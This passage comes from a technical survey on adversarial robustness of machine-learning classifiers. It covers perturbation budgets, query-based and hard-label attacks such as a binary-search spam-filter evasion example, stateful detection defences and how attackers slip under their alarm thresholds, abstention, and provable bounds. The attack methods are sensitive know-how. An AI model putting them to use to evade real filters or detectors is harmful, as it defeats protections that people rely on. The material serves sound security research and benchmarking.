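The full version has n encrypted copies and keys of length ℓ. A model of size ℓ is enough if the designer knows the distance, and one of size n·ℓ is enough for every distance in the class considered. An efficient attacker who chooses the distance last can fool any efficient classifier smaller than (n/2)·ℓ. With 10,000 copies, a designer who doesn't know the distance needs a model at least 5,000 times as large. The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and an artificial task, so it doesn't show that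 image classifiers need a similar increase in size. It does rule out a general method for making compact classifiers robust under distances chosen later. A challenge should publish P before the defender starts training, and a pass then counts only for that P.

### Budgets for phishing links and network traffic

Perturbation budgets like those used for images fit security data badly. Rajhans and Khawarev (*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, 2026) tested classifiers that detect phishing links and malicious network traffic. They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and let the attacker change each one by up to 0.3. On one set of traffic records, the accuracy of a classifier built from many small decision trees was 97.4% without an attack, but under a random-search attack it averaged 29.9% across budgets from 0 to 0.3.

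It's unclear how many of the altered records could exist. Rajhans and Khawarev point out that the number of packets in a connection constrains the number of bytes, so changing the two independently can produce a record that no real traffic would generate. They also converted text fields in the same dataset, such as the protocol, into whole-number codes, so the distance between two protocols depends on how the software happened to number them.

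Rajhans and Khawarev think the budget is more reasonable for phishing, since the attacker writes the page and controls most of its features. But those features take only two or three values. A yes/no feature that is evenly split has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the budget lets the attacker move it from 0 to 0.15, a value no link can have, but not from 0 to 1, which the attacker could do by rewriting the link. No other budget size would fix both problems. For data like this, it would make more sense to define P by what an attacker can do, such as adding a subdomain or sending extra packets, and to admit only valid records. Rajhans and Khawarev leave the restriction to valid records for future work.

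### When successful changes must exist

Some kinds of data place a provable limit on the budget that any imperfect classifier can withstand. Diochnos and colleagues' figure of 117 flips for 10,000 random bits is one case of a general rule. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings of n random bits, about 1.17√n flips are enough to raise its error to 50%, for any task and any type of classifier. The share of bits flipped falls as strings get longer, from 1.17% at 10,000 bits to 0.37%, or about 370 flips, at 100,000.

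The proof uses the set of strings that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker with r flips can reach this error set from any string within r flips of it, so the error under attack is the share of all strings that are in the set or within r flips of it. The defender does best when the error set grows as slowly as possible as r increases. In the plane, a disc gains less area than any other shape of the same area when a border of fixed width is added all round. Results of this kind are called isoperimetric inequalities. For bit strings, the slowest-growing shape is a Hamming ball, the set of all strings within some number of flips of a centre.

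It is therefore enough to do the calculation for a ball. Let the centre be the string of all zeros, so that the ball contains the strings with the fewest ones. A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The 1% with the fewest have up to about 4,884. To cover half of all strings, the ball has to grow until it includes those with 5,000 ones, which takes about 117 flips. Roughly as many again bring the error to 99%. In general, raising the error from μ to μ′ takes about

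r ≈ √n · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)) / 2

flips when n is large, where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A slightly weaker bound of 1.52√n flips, for going from 1% to 50%, holds for every n.

A 10,000-bit string can have anywhere from 0 to 10,000 ones, but 98% of such strings have between about 4,884 and 5,116. Most strings are therefore close to any set of reasonable size. This is an example of concentration of measure.

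The theorem uses the error-region definition, so the flips may change the true label while the classifier's answer stays the same. That would not be a successful attack in the challenge.

Photographs are also nothing like uniformly random strings. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* explains why this matters, using a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that covers prediction changes and applies even to perfect classifiers. Inputs are points in a cube whose n coordinates run from 0 to 1. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere, where 1 means an even spread over the whole cube. If the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class, a random member is either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance ε of a different answer, with probability at least

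1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

For U = 1 and ε = 1.74, the length of a change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph, the bound is above 99.999%. Once U reaches about 146,000, the bound falls to zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Even a class spread evenly over a slightly smaller cube, in which each of the 3,072 values covers 99.6% of its range, is denser than that.

The same paper measured real image classes at several resolutions and found that the share of the space they occupy shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. This violates the theorem's assumption, but it doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Attacks still became easier at higher resolutions of the same pictures. The paper does not settle whether the data or the design of the networks causes this.

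Other papers have directly estimated how much concentration limits robustness on real images. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concluded that it was not the only reason classifiers are vulnerable. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) used a better estimate and found that concentration would still allow a robust accuracy above 93.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, almost as high as natural error permits. Nobody knows whether a training algorithm could find a classifier this robust. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that these limits also depend on the labels, which estimates based on concentration alone ignore.

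Some proofs make assumptions about the network instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) gives one for random networks and cites earlier ones for trained networks of depth two. These proofs don't cover the deep trained networks that people use.

### The best results at 8/255

The best robust accuracy reported for CIFAR-10 at the standard budget is 73.71%, well below what concentration would allow. An undefended network scores zero at the same budget. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, presented the best model, which still leads the public leaderboard RobustBench. RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers the model's score if anyone finds a stronger attack. The second-place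 model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under attacks adapted to its design.

The leading model's ordinary accuracy is 93.68%. For a challenge point drawn at random from the images it labels correctly, the chance that these attacks find a successful change is

(93.68 − 73.71) / 93.68 ≈ 21%

or about one in five. For the other 79% of points, the attacks failed to find a successful change, but one may still exist. AutoAttack has access to the model itself, so an attacker who sees only its outputs may do worse.

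Some of the classifier's apparent errors occur because the attack changed what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people and the language model GPT-4 to label the 2,629 altered images that the classifier got wrong. They called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. About 280 of those (39%) clearly showed another class, and most of the people chose the same class as the classifier. The rest showed no clear object. So even a budget of 8/255 breaks the condition on the true class for nearly 3% of the 10,000 test images. This figure is rough because all three people belonged to the research team. It could also be too low, since AutoAttack is designed to fool the classifier, not to alter the true class.

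If people correctly labelled every altered image that the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that current methods would reach only about 90% even with unlimited computing power, based on how robustness grew with model size and training data. Removing invalid images from the benchmark, as they propose, raises the model's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, leaving the gap at about 17 points.

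## Stating what the attacker may see and ask

The budget limits what the attacker may do to the challenge point, but a challenge must also limit what the attacker can find out beforehand. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) contains most of the parts of such a rule, eight years before the term "adversarial example" appeared.

Their attacker is a spammer. The spammer has a preferred message, the one with the best sales pitch, and pays a cost for every departure from it:

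a(x) = Σ aᵢ · |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ|

Here x⁰ is the preferred message and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knew the filter perfectly, but Lowd and Meek's spammer starts with only one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. The spammer may submit any other message to see whether it passes, and must find the lowest-cost message that does. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the filter's description. In the terms of the challenge, x⁰ is the challenge point and a cap on a(x) is the budget.

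### A search that halves the interval

Lowd and Meek's first method works on linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose a filter blocks a message when 2u + v is greater than 8. The spammer knows neither the weights nor the threshold. The spammer's preferred message has u = 5 and v = 4, and changing either feature costs 1 per unit. A message with u = 0 and v = 0 passes.

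The spammer first moves from the blocked message towards the passing one, one feature at a time, until the answer changes. Here, setting u to 0 is enough, so with v = 4 the boundary lies between u = 0 and u = 5. Each further query tests the midpoint of the remaining interval.

| Query | u | Answer | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | blocked | 0 and 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | passes | 1.25 and 2.5 |
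| 3 | 1.875 | passes | 1.875 and 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.1875 | blocked | 1.875 and 2.1875 |
| 5 | 2.03125 | blocked | 1.875 and 2.03125 |

Setting u to 1.875 costs 3.125, while the lowest-cost change, setting u to 2, costs 3. Similar searches along the other features give their weights relative to u. The spammer then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, because changing another feature would achieve less for the same cost. In this example that feature is u, since getting the message through by lowering v alone would cost 6. Lowd and Meek proved that, for any ε above zero, the method finds a change whose cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, and the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

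The search is adaptive because each query depends on the previous answer. If the spammer had to send all five queries at once, it would be best to space them evenly, which would leave an interval of 0.83 instead of 0.16. Matching the adaptive search would take 31 queries in one batch. But with two batches of 31, the spammer could narrow the interval 1,024-fold, as much as with ten adaptive queries. A challenge should therefore limit the number of rounds as well as the total number of queries. The proof by Shi and colleagues allows only one round.

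### Spam filters with yes/no features

A word is either in a message or not, so the spammer can't change one feature by as much as necessary and usually has to change several. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists.

If every change counts equally, the spammer can still find a message that passes the filter with few changes to the preferred one. The search starts from the legitimate message, treated as a list of changes to the preferred message. It undoes any change that isn't needed to pass, replaces two changes with a single new one wherever the result still passes, and stops when neither step works. The result has at most twice as many changes as necessary. If some solution had fewer than half as many, its most useful change would help more than the two least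 useful changes in the current list combined, and the search would have made that swap.

If the search stops at ten changed words, the filter fails at a budget of ten, and no attack can succeed at a budget of four or less. It remains unknown whether an attack can succeed at budgets from five to nine.

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two kinds of linear filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could add or remove only the words on a given list. The table gives medians over 1,000 runs.

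| Word list | Filter | Words changed | Cost relative to cheapest | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |

The worst result changed 1.5 times as many words as the minimum, better than the factor of 2 that the proof allows. These figures exclude the runs in which the spammer found no word that mattered, which made up 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could overcome this failure by starting from a different pair of messages.

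### Why a query isn't an attempt

The spammer in these experiments sends trial messages to a test account behind the same filter. The spammer already has a passing message at the start, and many trial messages also pass, so the spammer would win immediately if the challenge counted every passing message as a win. The spammer also faces no penalty when a trial message is blocked.

Query points are harder to separate from the challenge point when a query lies within the budget. An attacker who queries x + ρ and sees a wrong label can return the same ρ as the final answer, which will work if the classifier is fixed and has no memory. One could ban such queries, much as some encryption games let the attacker ask for decryptions of any message except the challenge message. But a public service can't enforce this ban without knowing which input the attacker cares about, so passing a challenge with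 the ban would be weak evidence that a service that answers everyone is secure.

A threat model should let the attacker test inputs before the real attempt only if the attacker being modelled could do so. Someone with a copy of a phone app can try thousands of pictures in private, but someone at a guarded door may get only one try.

### Two ways to attack with labels alone

When attackers can see only an image classifier's labels, one of the two main kinds of attack is to train a substitute model on the classifier's answers and attack the substitute, as Papernot and colleagues did. Shi and colleagues say this takes between 0 and 10 rounds of queries, where each round can contain many queries.

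The second family searches along the target's decision boundary, where its predicted label changes. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) gives a short history of these methods. The Boundary Attack (2018) starts from an image that the target already mislabels and takes random steps along the boundary to find mislabelled images closer to the original. HopSkipJump (2020) estimates which way the boundary faces before each step. It then uses a binary search, like the spammer's, to return to the boundary.

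Later methods search over directions instead of points. A direction d gives each pixel value a sign, +1 or −1, and its radius is the distance at which the label first changes:

g(d) = min { r > 0 : F(x + r·d) ≠ y }

The attack succeeds once the radius g(d) is within the ℓ∞ budget. RayS starts with every sign positive and flips them in blocks, first half the image at a time, then a quarter, and so on, keeping each flip that shortens the radius. Measuring a radius takes a binary search, but a newer method, ADBA, can usually reject a flip with a single query at the best radius found so far. If the classifier still gives the correct label there, the flip doesn't shorten the radius.

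Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, also improved the starting direction. They derived it from the image's statistics, without any queries, and then flipped connected patches that share a sign. They compared the methods on 200 ImageNet pictures, using an undefended ResNet-50 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255.

| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
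|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In 2019 Shi and colleagues wrote that boundary attacks needed at least 10,000 adaptive queries. Liu and colleagues later needed only 10 to 20 queries on four commercial image-labelling services. CLIP, a large model, was harder to attack, with 78.5% success after 1,000 queries. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2019 one, because the early attacks tried to make the change to the image as small as possible, while Liu and colleagues stop once the change is within a fixed and fairly generous limit. Even so, a limit of a few thousand queries no longer rules out boundary attacks, as it would have in 2019.

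Attacks that need one particular wrong label are harder, because most directions never reach it. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this on ImageNet in *GuidedRay*. Directions taken from an image of the desired class reached that label 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions taken from an image of some other class. They tested their attack with limits of 500 to 5,000 queries and gave the attacker at least one correctly classified image of the desired class. A challenge of this kind should state both the query limit and the attacker's access to such images.

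An attacker can combine transfer-based and query-based attacks. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradients of substitute models to guide a search over directions, which reduces the number of queries to the target.

### A black-box search with a proof

None of these attacks is guaranteed to find a successful change to a given image. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) proved such a guarantee for a substitute-model attack under certain conditions.

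The attacker asks the target to label about 300 ordinary images close to x and trains a substitute on those labels. It then looks for an adversarial example for the substitute within distance δ of x. If that example doesn't fool the target, the attacker adds it to the training set with the target's label, retrains the substitute and searches again in a smaller region around the failed example. In every round, the radius of this region shrinks to at most t times its previous value, where t < 1.

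The proof needs the substitute to agree with the target on every stored image by a margin ε, and the substitute's scores to change by at most γ per unit of distance. It also assumes that the attack on the substitute succeeds in every round. Some example must then fool the target by the time the number of rounds k satisfies

tᵏ ≤ ε / (δ·γ)

The experiments used t = 0.99. If δγ/ε were 100, the bound would be 459 rounds.

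After k failures, the search region has a radius of at most δtᵏ. The retrained substitute gives the last failed example its original label with margin ε, and its scores can change by at most γδtᵏ within the region. Once γδtᵏ is no more than ε, nothing in the region can fool the substitute, which contradicts the assumption that the attack on it always succeeds. So an earlier example must have fooled the target.

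This can't produce an adversarial example where none exists. If the target gives the same label to everything within δ of x, every round fails on the target, and eventually the attack on the substitute fails too. The proof establishes that the search ends either with a successful change or with one of its conditions broken. Chistyakova and Pautov leave relaxing the condition on the substitute to future work.

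In their label-only experiments, the attack succeeded on all 100 images for each model and dataset, using an average of 291 to 490 queries, but the changes were large. On ResNet-50, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.061 for CIFAR-10, about twice the usual budget of 8/255, and 0.153 for ImageNet, above even the 0.125 they give as the initial value of δ. HopSkipJump also scored 100% in their ImageNet test after 500 queries, with an average change of at least 0.36. Liu and colleagues enforced a budget of 0.05 and measured 20.5% for the same method and number of queries, so a success rate is not very informative without a budget.

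### When an attack must need many queries

A better attack can show that fewer queries are enough, but proving that many are necessary requires ruling out every possible attack that uses fewer. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves such lower bounds, so its results concern query-bounded security. Its attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm, the data distribution and the true labels. Only the training examples and any random bits used in training are secret.

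The attacker may ask up to q yes/no questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers, and must then commit to a rule that assigns a change to every input. Query complexity is the smallest q that lets some attacker cause at least half the error that an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could cause, with probability 0.99 over the draw of the training set.

The definition is meaningful only if something is kept secret from the attacker, because an attacker who had the training set and a learning algorithm with no randomness could rebuild the classifier without making any queries. Shi and colleagues make the training data public, so in their challenge the secrecy has to come entirely from the hidden random bits.

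The main bound comes from counting. Let p be the highest probability, over everything random in training, that any single fixed rule succeeds. With q yes/no answers, the attacker can arrive at no more than 2^q different rules, so the overall chance of success is at most 2^q · p. Succeeding 99% of the time therefore requires

q ≥ log₂(0.99 / p)

If the best single rule works against one in a million possible classifiers and each query has two possible answers, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. If each answer can be any of ten labels or an abstention, 2^q becomes 11^q and the bound falls to 6. Scores can take far more values than labels, so they lower the bound further.

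Attacks need many queries only if training produces classifiers whose mistakes lie in unpredictable places. Głuch and Urbanke show how much this depends on the learning algorithm, using a task in which the two classes are parallel line segments. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so an attacker who finds its boundary in one place learns almost nothing about where it lies far away. The number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. If the learner instead fits a straight line between the segments, the attacker can locate the line by finding two points on it with binary search, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

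That bound applies to attacks on inputs in general. An attacker with a single challenge point x only has to explore the small area around x, however many training examples lie elsewhere. The local independence that protects the nearest-neighbour classifier as a whole therefore does not protect x. Głuch and Urbanke mention the number of queries needed to attack a given point as a separate question worth studying.

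Two of their other results apply more widely but give weak guarantees. The first is that an attacker needs more queries against a more accurate classifier, provided that no input is much more likely than average to be misclassified. For an error of 2^(−k), the lower bound on queries is proportional to k. At an error of 1%, the bound is at most six queries, even if an attacker with full knowledge could make the classifier wrong everywhere. The second is a defence that adds randomness to any existing two-class classifier and at most doubles its error. For inputs with 3,072 values, it would guarantee that an attacker needs 1,000 queries only if changes to the input were limited to about 1/55,000 of the distance between the classes, ignoring an unspecified constant.

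### Writing the attacker's knowledge down

These works give their attackers different knowledge, though all of them hide the parameters.

| | Training data | Answer to a query | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowd and Meek | not given | label | polynomially many, adaptive |
| Shi and colleagues | public | label or ω | one batch in the proof |
| Głuch and Urbanke | secret, but distribution known | label | at most q, adaptive |
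| Yuan and colleagues | not given | label | 500 to 5,000, adaptive |

The term "black-box" applies to every row, so it doesn't specify the details of the attacker's access. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, proposed a standard way to state them. They sort the attacker's knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence, and represent each item as an oracle that the attacker can consult. An oracle that answers queries also tracks how many remain.

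Some kinds of access include others. An attacker with the parameters can compute the scores, and one with the scores can determine the label, so security against an attacker with the parameters implies security against one who sees only scores or labels. But having the training set and being able to query labels can't be ranked, since neither provides the other. A claim about one doesn't establish a claim about the other, so a challenge has to state whether the attacker has each.

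Fenaux and Kerschbaum used the scheme to compare recent attacks on undefended ImageNet models. An attack that could only query the model for labels succeeded 99.49% of the time, and one that made no queries but had the training data and procedure succeeded 93.48% of the time. The published tests used different budgets and distances, so small differences between these success rates mean little. Still, it seems clear that hiding the parameters of an undefended model gives little protection.

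*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines one security game for classifiers, chatbots and AI agents. Four switches determine whether the attacker can see the trained model, query it, tamper with its training data or add material to what it receives along with a user's request. The game doesn't cover attackers with partial inside knowledge, such as the one in Shi and colleagues, because no switch reveals the training data while hiding the parameters. It also doesn't limit the number of queries and lets the attacker choose any input, so the query budget and challenge point would have to be added.

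Two of its rules would be useful in any challenge. It excludes trivial wins, such as training a model to claim that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. It also subtracts the rate at which the system fails without an attacker, so natural errors don't add to the attacker's score.

### What secrecy about a defence is worth

None of the 83 papers that Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered gave the attacker information about the defence. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured how much it helps an attacker to know whether the target has a defence, by running nine transfer attacks on 181 models. The attacks usually worked better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. The table gives the target's average error under one of these attacks on ImageNet.

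| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces whether the model is defended, the best option is to defend it. The attacker responds with a defended substitute, and the error is 36.41%. If both sides choose in secret, the defender does best by using an undefended model at random 21.53% of the time. The attacker can't match the substitute to both kinds of model, and the expected error falls by 0.34 percentage points to 36.07%. Across the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, secrecy lowered the error by 0.02 to 1.04 points in eleven cases and made no difference in the other seven.

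So this secret makes very little difference, and it is easy to guess, since most defenders should defend. A challenge can make it public and lose almost nothing. The result doesn't extend to a secret with a huge number of equally likely values, like the random bits of Shi and colleagues.

### A classifier that remembers past queries

Fenaux and colleagues left out attacks that query the target because they thought rate limits could mostly stop them. But more than half of Liu and colleagues' attacks succeeded within 50 queries, so the limit would have to be very low. A server can also look for many nearly identical images, which an attacker submits when following a decision boundary.

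Defences that do this are called stateful. *AdvQDet* (2024) describes the typical design, which stores past queries and compares each new one with the most similar stored query. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), an early version used account information to link a user's queries, while the Blacklight system compares a short fingerprint of each query with those of all users' queries. A third approach flags accounts that send many inputs close to the decision boundary.

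When the server stores earlier queries, its answer to an input depends on them. F(x + ρ) no longer has a single value, so the winning condition must specify which query history applies. If the attacker has already tested inputs near x, the server may reject the final input because it resembles them. If the server keeps a separate memory for each account, the attacker could test inputs from one account and submit the final input from another. The challenge must therefore specify how many accounts the attacker may open, whether they share a memory, and how long the server keeps it.

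The threat model also has to say what happens after an alarm. In a test against Blacklight, Liu and colleagues counted an attack as failed as soon as it triggered the alarm, which was set to 25 matches within a window of 50. A randomised version of their attack never triggered it. If the server only refused the suspicious query and kept answering others, the threat model would be different, because the attacker could also learn from the refusals.

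Honest users matter more for a stateful defence than for a classifier without memory, because a defence based on similarity may mistake a security camera's stream of nearly identical pictures for an attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes this problem in defences that compare queries one pair at a time, and adds that attackers can adjust their steps to keep each pair just below the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these attacks but raise more false alarms, so results for a stateful defence need to include its false-alarm rate on realistic sequences of honest queries, not just on single test images.

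No memory of queries helps against a transfer attack computed entirely on a substitute, because the server sees only the final input.

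## Letting the classifier abstain, and deciding what counts as a win

A classifier that can abstain by returning ω can give an answer that is neither right nor wrong, so the rules of the challenge must specify which side an abstention favours. For Shi and colleagues, this depends on who sent the input. An abstention is a failure when an honest user wants the true label, but it doesn't help an attacker trying to pass for someone else, because the system hasn't identified them as that person.

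Shi and colleagues therefore measure two accuracies:

- **true accuracy**, the share of unaltered inputs x for which F(x) = y;
- **adversarial accuracy**, the share of altered inputs x̂ for which F(x̂) is either y or ω.

A classifier that always abstains has 0% true accuracy and 100% adversarial accuracy. It can't lose the challenge either, since a challenge point must satisfy F(x) = y and this classifier has no such points. Adversarial accuracy therefore means little unless true accuracy is reported alongside it. Designers can also trade one for the other. The ensemble of Shi and colleagues abstains when its members' votes don't match any class closely enough, and requiring a closer match raises adversarial accuracy but lowers true accuracy, so both should be measured at the same setting.

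Even then, two averages don't determine how many challenge points the attack succeeds on. Suppose true accuracy is 80% and adversarial accuracy is 90%, so the attack succeeds on 10% of inputs. If those inputs are all among the 80% that the classifier gets right, the attack succeeds on one challenge point in eight, but if they are all among the other 20%, it succeeds on none.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) uses a stricter measure, which counts an input as a success only if the classifier labels x correctly and returns y or ω for every altered version within the budget. In the example, the share of inputs that meet this standard is between 70% and 80%. Dividing that share by true accuracy gives the share of challenge points that survive.

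### When the attacker changes nothing

In the game of Garg and colleagues, the challenge point is a random draw, so the classifier may already mislabel it or abstain on it. They judge an unaltered input by a separate rule:

- if x′ = x, the attacker wins whenever the output is not the true label, and an abstention counts as a win;
- if x′ ≠ x, the attacker wins only if the change is within the budget and the output is neither the true label nor an abstention.

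Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 inputs correctly, mislabels 4 and abstains on 6, and no change within the budget alters any output. Its ordinary risk is 10%. Without the first rule, the attacker would win only on the 4 mislabelled inputs, so the risk under attack would be 4%, lower than the ordinary risk. With the rule, the attacker also wins by submitting unchanged the 6 inputs on which the classifier abstains, which raises the risk under attack to 10%. A classifier that always abstains would have a risk under attack of 0% without the rule and 100% with it.

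Shi and colleagues don't need this rule, because their challenge point is always one the classifier labels correctly. An attacker who returns it unchanged gets F(x) back and loses.

### A factor of two in the budget

Tramèr proved that letting a classifier abstain at most doubles the size of the changes it can withstand, if changes are measured by a distance and computing time doesn't matter. A classifier that may abstain and withstands every change up to ε can be turned into one that always answers and withstands every change up to ε/2. This is a smaller advantage than one might expect, since noticing that something is wrong with an input seems much easier than working out what it originally was.

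The new classifier first runs the old one. If the old one gives a label, the new one returns it. If the old one abstains on an input x̂, the new one searches every input within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the old classifier labels, and returns that label.

To see why this works, suppose the old classifier is robust at x, and the attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. The search always finds a point, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the old classifier labels it. Any point it finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. The old classifier gives only y or ω within that distance, so the label must be y.

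On the number line, where the original classifier abstains from 0.1 to 0.3, the point 0.45 withstands an attack with a budget of 0.35. With half that budget, the attacker can move the point to 0.275, where the original classifier abstains. The new classifier then searches from 0.1 to 0.45 and finds only the correct label, B.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 can be made to withstand changes up to ε if it abstains whenever some input within ε/2 gets a different label. But it then also abstains on ordinary inputs near a boundary, so its accuracy on ordinary inputs may be no higher than the original classifier's robust accuracy. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, found a similar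 tradeoff in a two-class model, where any gain in robustness reduces performance on ordinary inputs, no matter how the designer chooses the region where the classifier abstains.

The reduction gives a quick check on claims about detectors, Tramèr's term for classifiers that may abstain. Claiming 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 with abstention is as strong as claiming 90% at 4/255 without it. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. The designers of one CIFAR-10 detector claimed at least 75% against changes of Euclidean length 2.9, when the best classifier reached 30% at half that length. Those of an MNIST detector claimed at least 74% even when the allowed change was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class. Most of the designers had tried only fixed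 attacks that weren't adapted to their detector.

The same check works with current figures. The best CIFAR-10 classifier has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, so a claim that a detector reaches 85% at 16/255 also implies a large advance in ordinary robust classification.

The reduction requires a search that is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr accepts this but argues that nobody knows how to use extra computation at answering time to gain robustness, and that what limits robustness seems to be a shortage of training data, which the reduction doesn't add to. On that view, a surprising claim remains surprising even if the classifier it implies would be too slow to run. This is a good reason to suspect the claim, but it doesn't refute it.

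The argument also has a gap when applied to the challenge, because Tramèr counts an input as broken if a harmful change exists, even if nobody could find it. A detector whose harmful changes are hard to find could score badly on this measure and still be secure in the challenge. The theorem would then guarantee almost nothing about the classifier built from it, and the search might even find an error that the attacker couldn't. So the factor of two doesn't limit how much abstention can help against attackers with bounded computing power.

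### Changes with no size limit

Abstention can help far more when the attacker's changes are large but poorly aimed. In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) studied attacks in feature space, which change the numbers a network computes just before its final layer. A tiny change to an image can move these numbers a long way. The attacker in their model can move them any distance, but only along a random direction that the classifier doesn't know. They assume that the true label stays the same.

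A classifier that can't abstain must label every point in this space. In a large enough ball, at least one class must fill no more than half the volume. If x belongs to that class, a random point in the ball has a different label at least about half the time, and an attacker whose direction leads to that point can reach it. Balcan and colleagues proved that this attack succeeds against nearly every member of the class with probability close to one half or higher, whatever shape the classes have.

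Their defence labels a point only if it lies within a distance τ of a training example, and copies that example's label. Everywhere else it abstains. The attacker now has to pass within τ of an example from another class, and a random line through a space of many dimensions will almost certainly miss. With n dimensions and m training examples, the chance of success is at most about

m · (cτ/r)^(n−1)

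where r is the distance from x to the nearest example of another class and c is a constant. If cτ/r is one half and there are 10,000 examples, the bound is below 10⁻²⁶ in 101 dimensions. In three dimensions it is above 1 and guarantees nothing. A smaller τ makes attacks harder but also makes the classifier abstain on more honest inputs.

This doesn't contradict Tramèr's theorem, because his construction has to search the set of changes the attacker can make, and here the classifier would need to know the random direction to do that.

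*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) removes even the restriction on direction. The attacker may submit any input, as in the bird-or-bicycle contest. A classifier that always answers can't guarantee few errors in this setting, because some inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Allowing it to abstain isn't enough by itself. If it decides in advance where to abstain and still misclassifies a single input, the attacker can submit that input a thousand times.

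Their algorithm, Rejectron, avoids this by waiting for the whole batch of test inputs before it decides where to abstain:

1. It trains a classifier h on labelled examples.
2. It receives the test inputs, without labels. The attacker, who knows h and the algorithm, may have replaced any number of them.
3. It looks for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on many of the test inputs it still accepts. It then abstains wherever the two disagree.
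4. It repeats the third step until it finds no such classifier.

The proof assumes that the true rule is of the same type as h. If h were wrong on many accepted test inputs, the true rule would agree with h on the training examples but disagree with it on those inputs, so the search would have continued. Rejectron also never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on honest test inputs, which come from the same source as the training examples.

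With n training examples and n test inputs, the share of errors in the batch and the share of honest inputs on which Rejectron abstains are each at most

√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers of this type can label in every possible way. For rules that say "yes" inside some interval on a line and "no" outside it, d is 2. With δ at 1%, the bound is then about 7.6% for 10,000 examples and 0.9% for a million.

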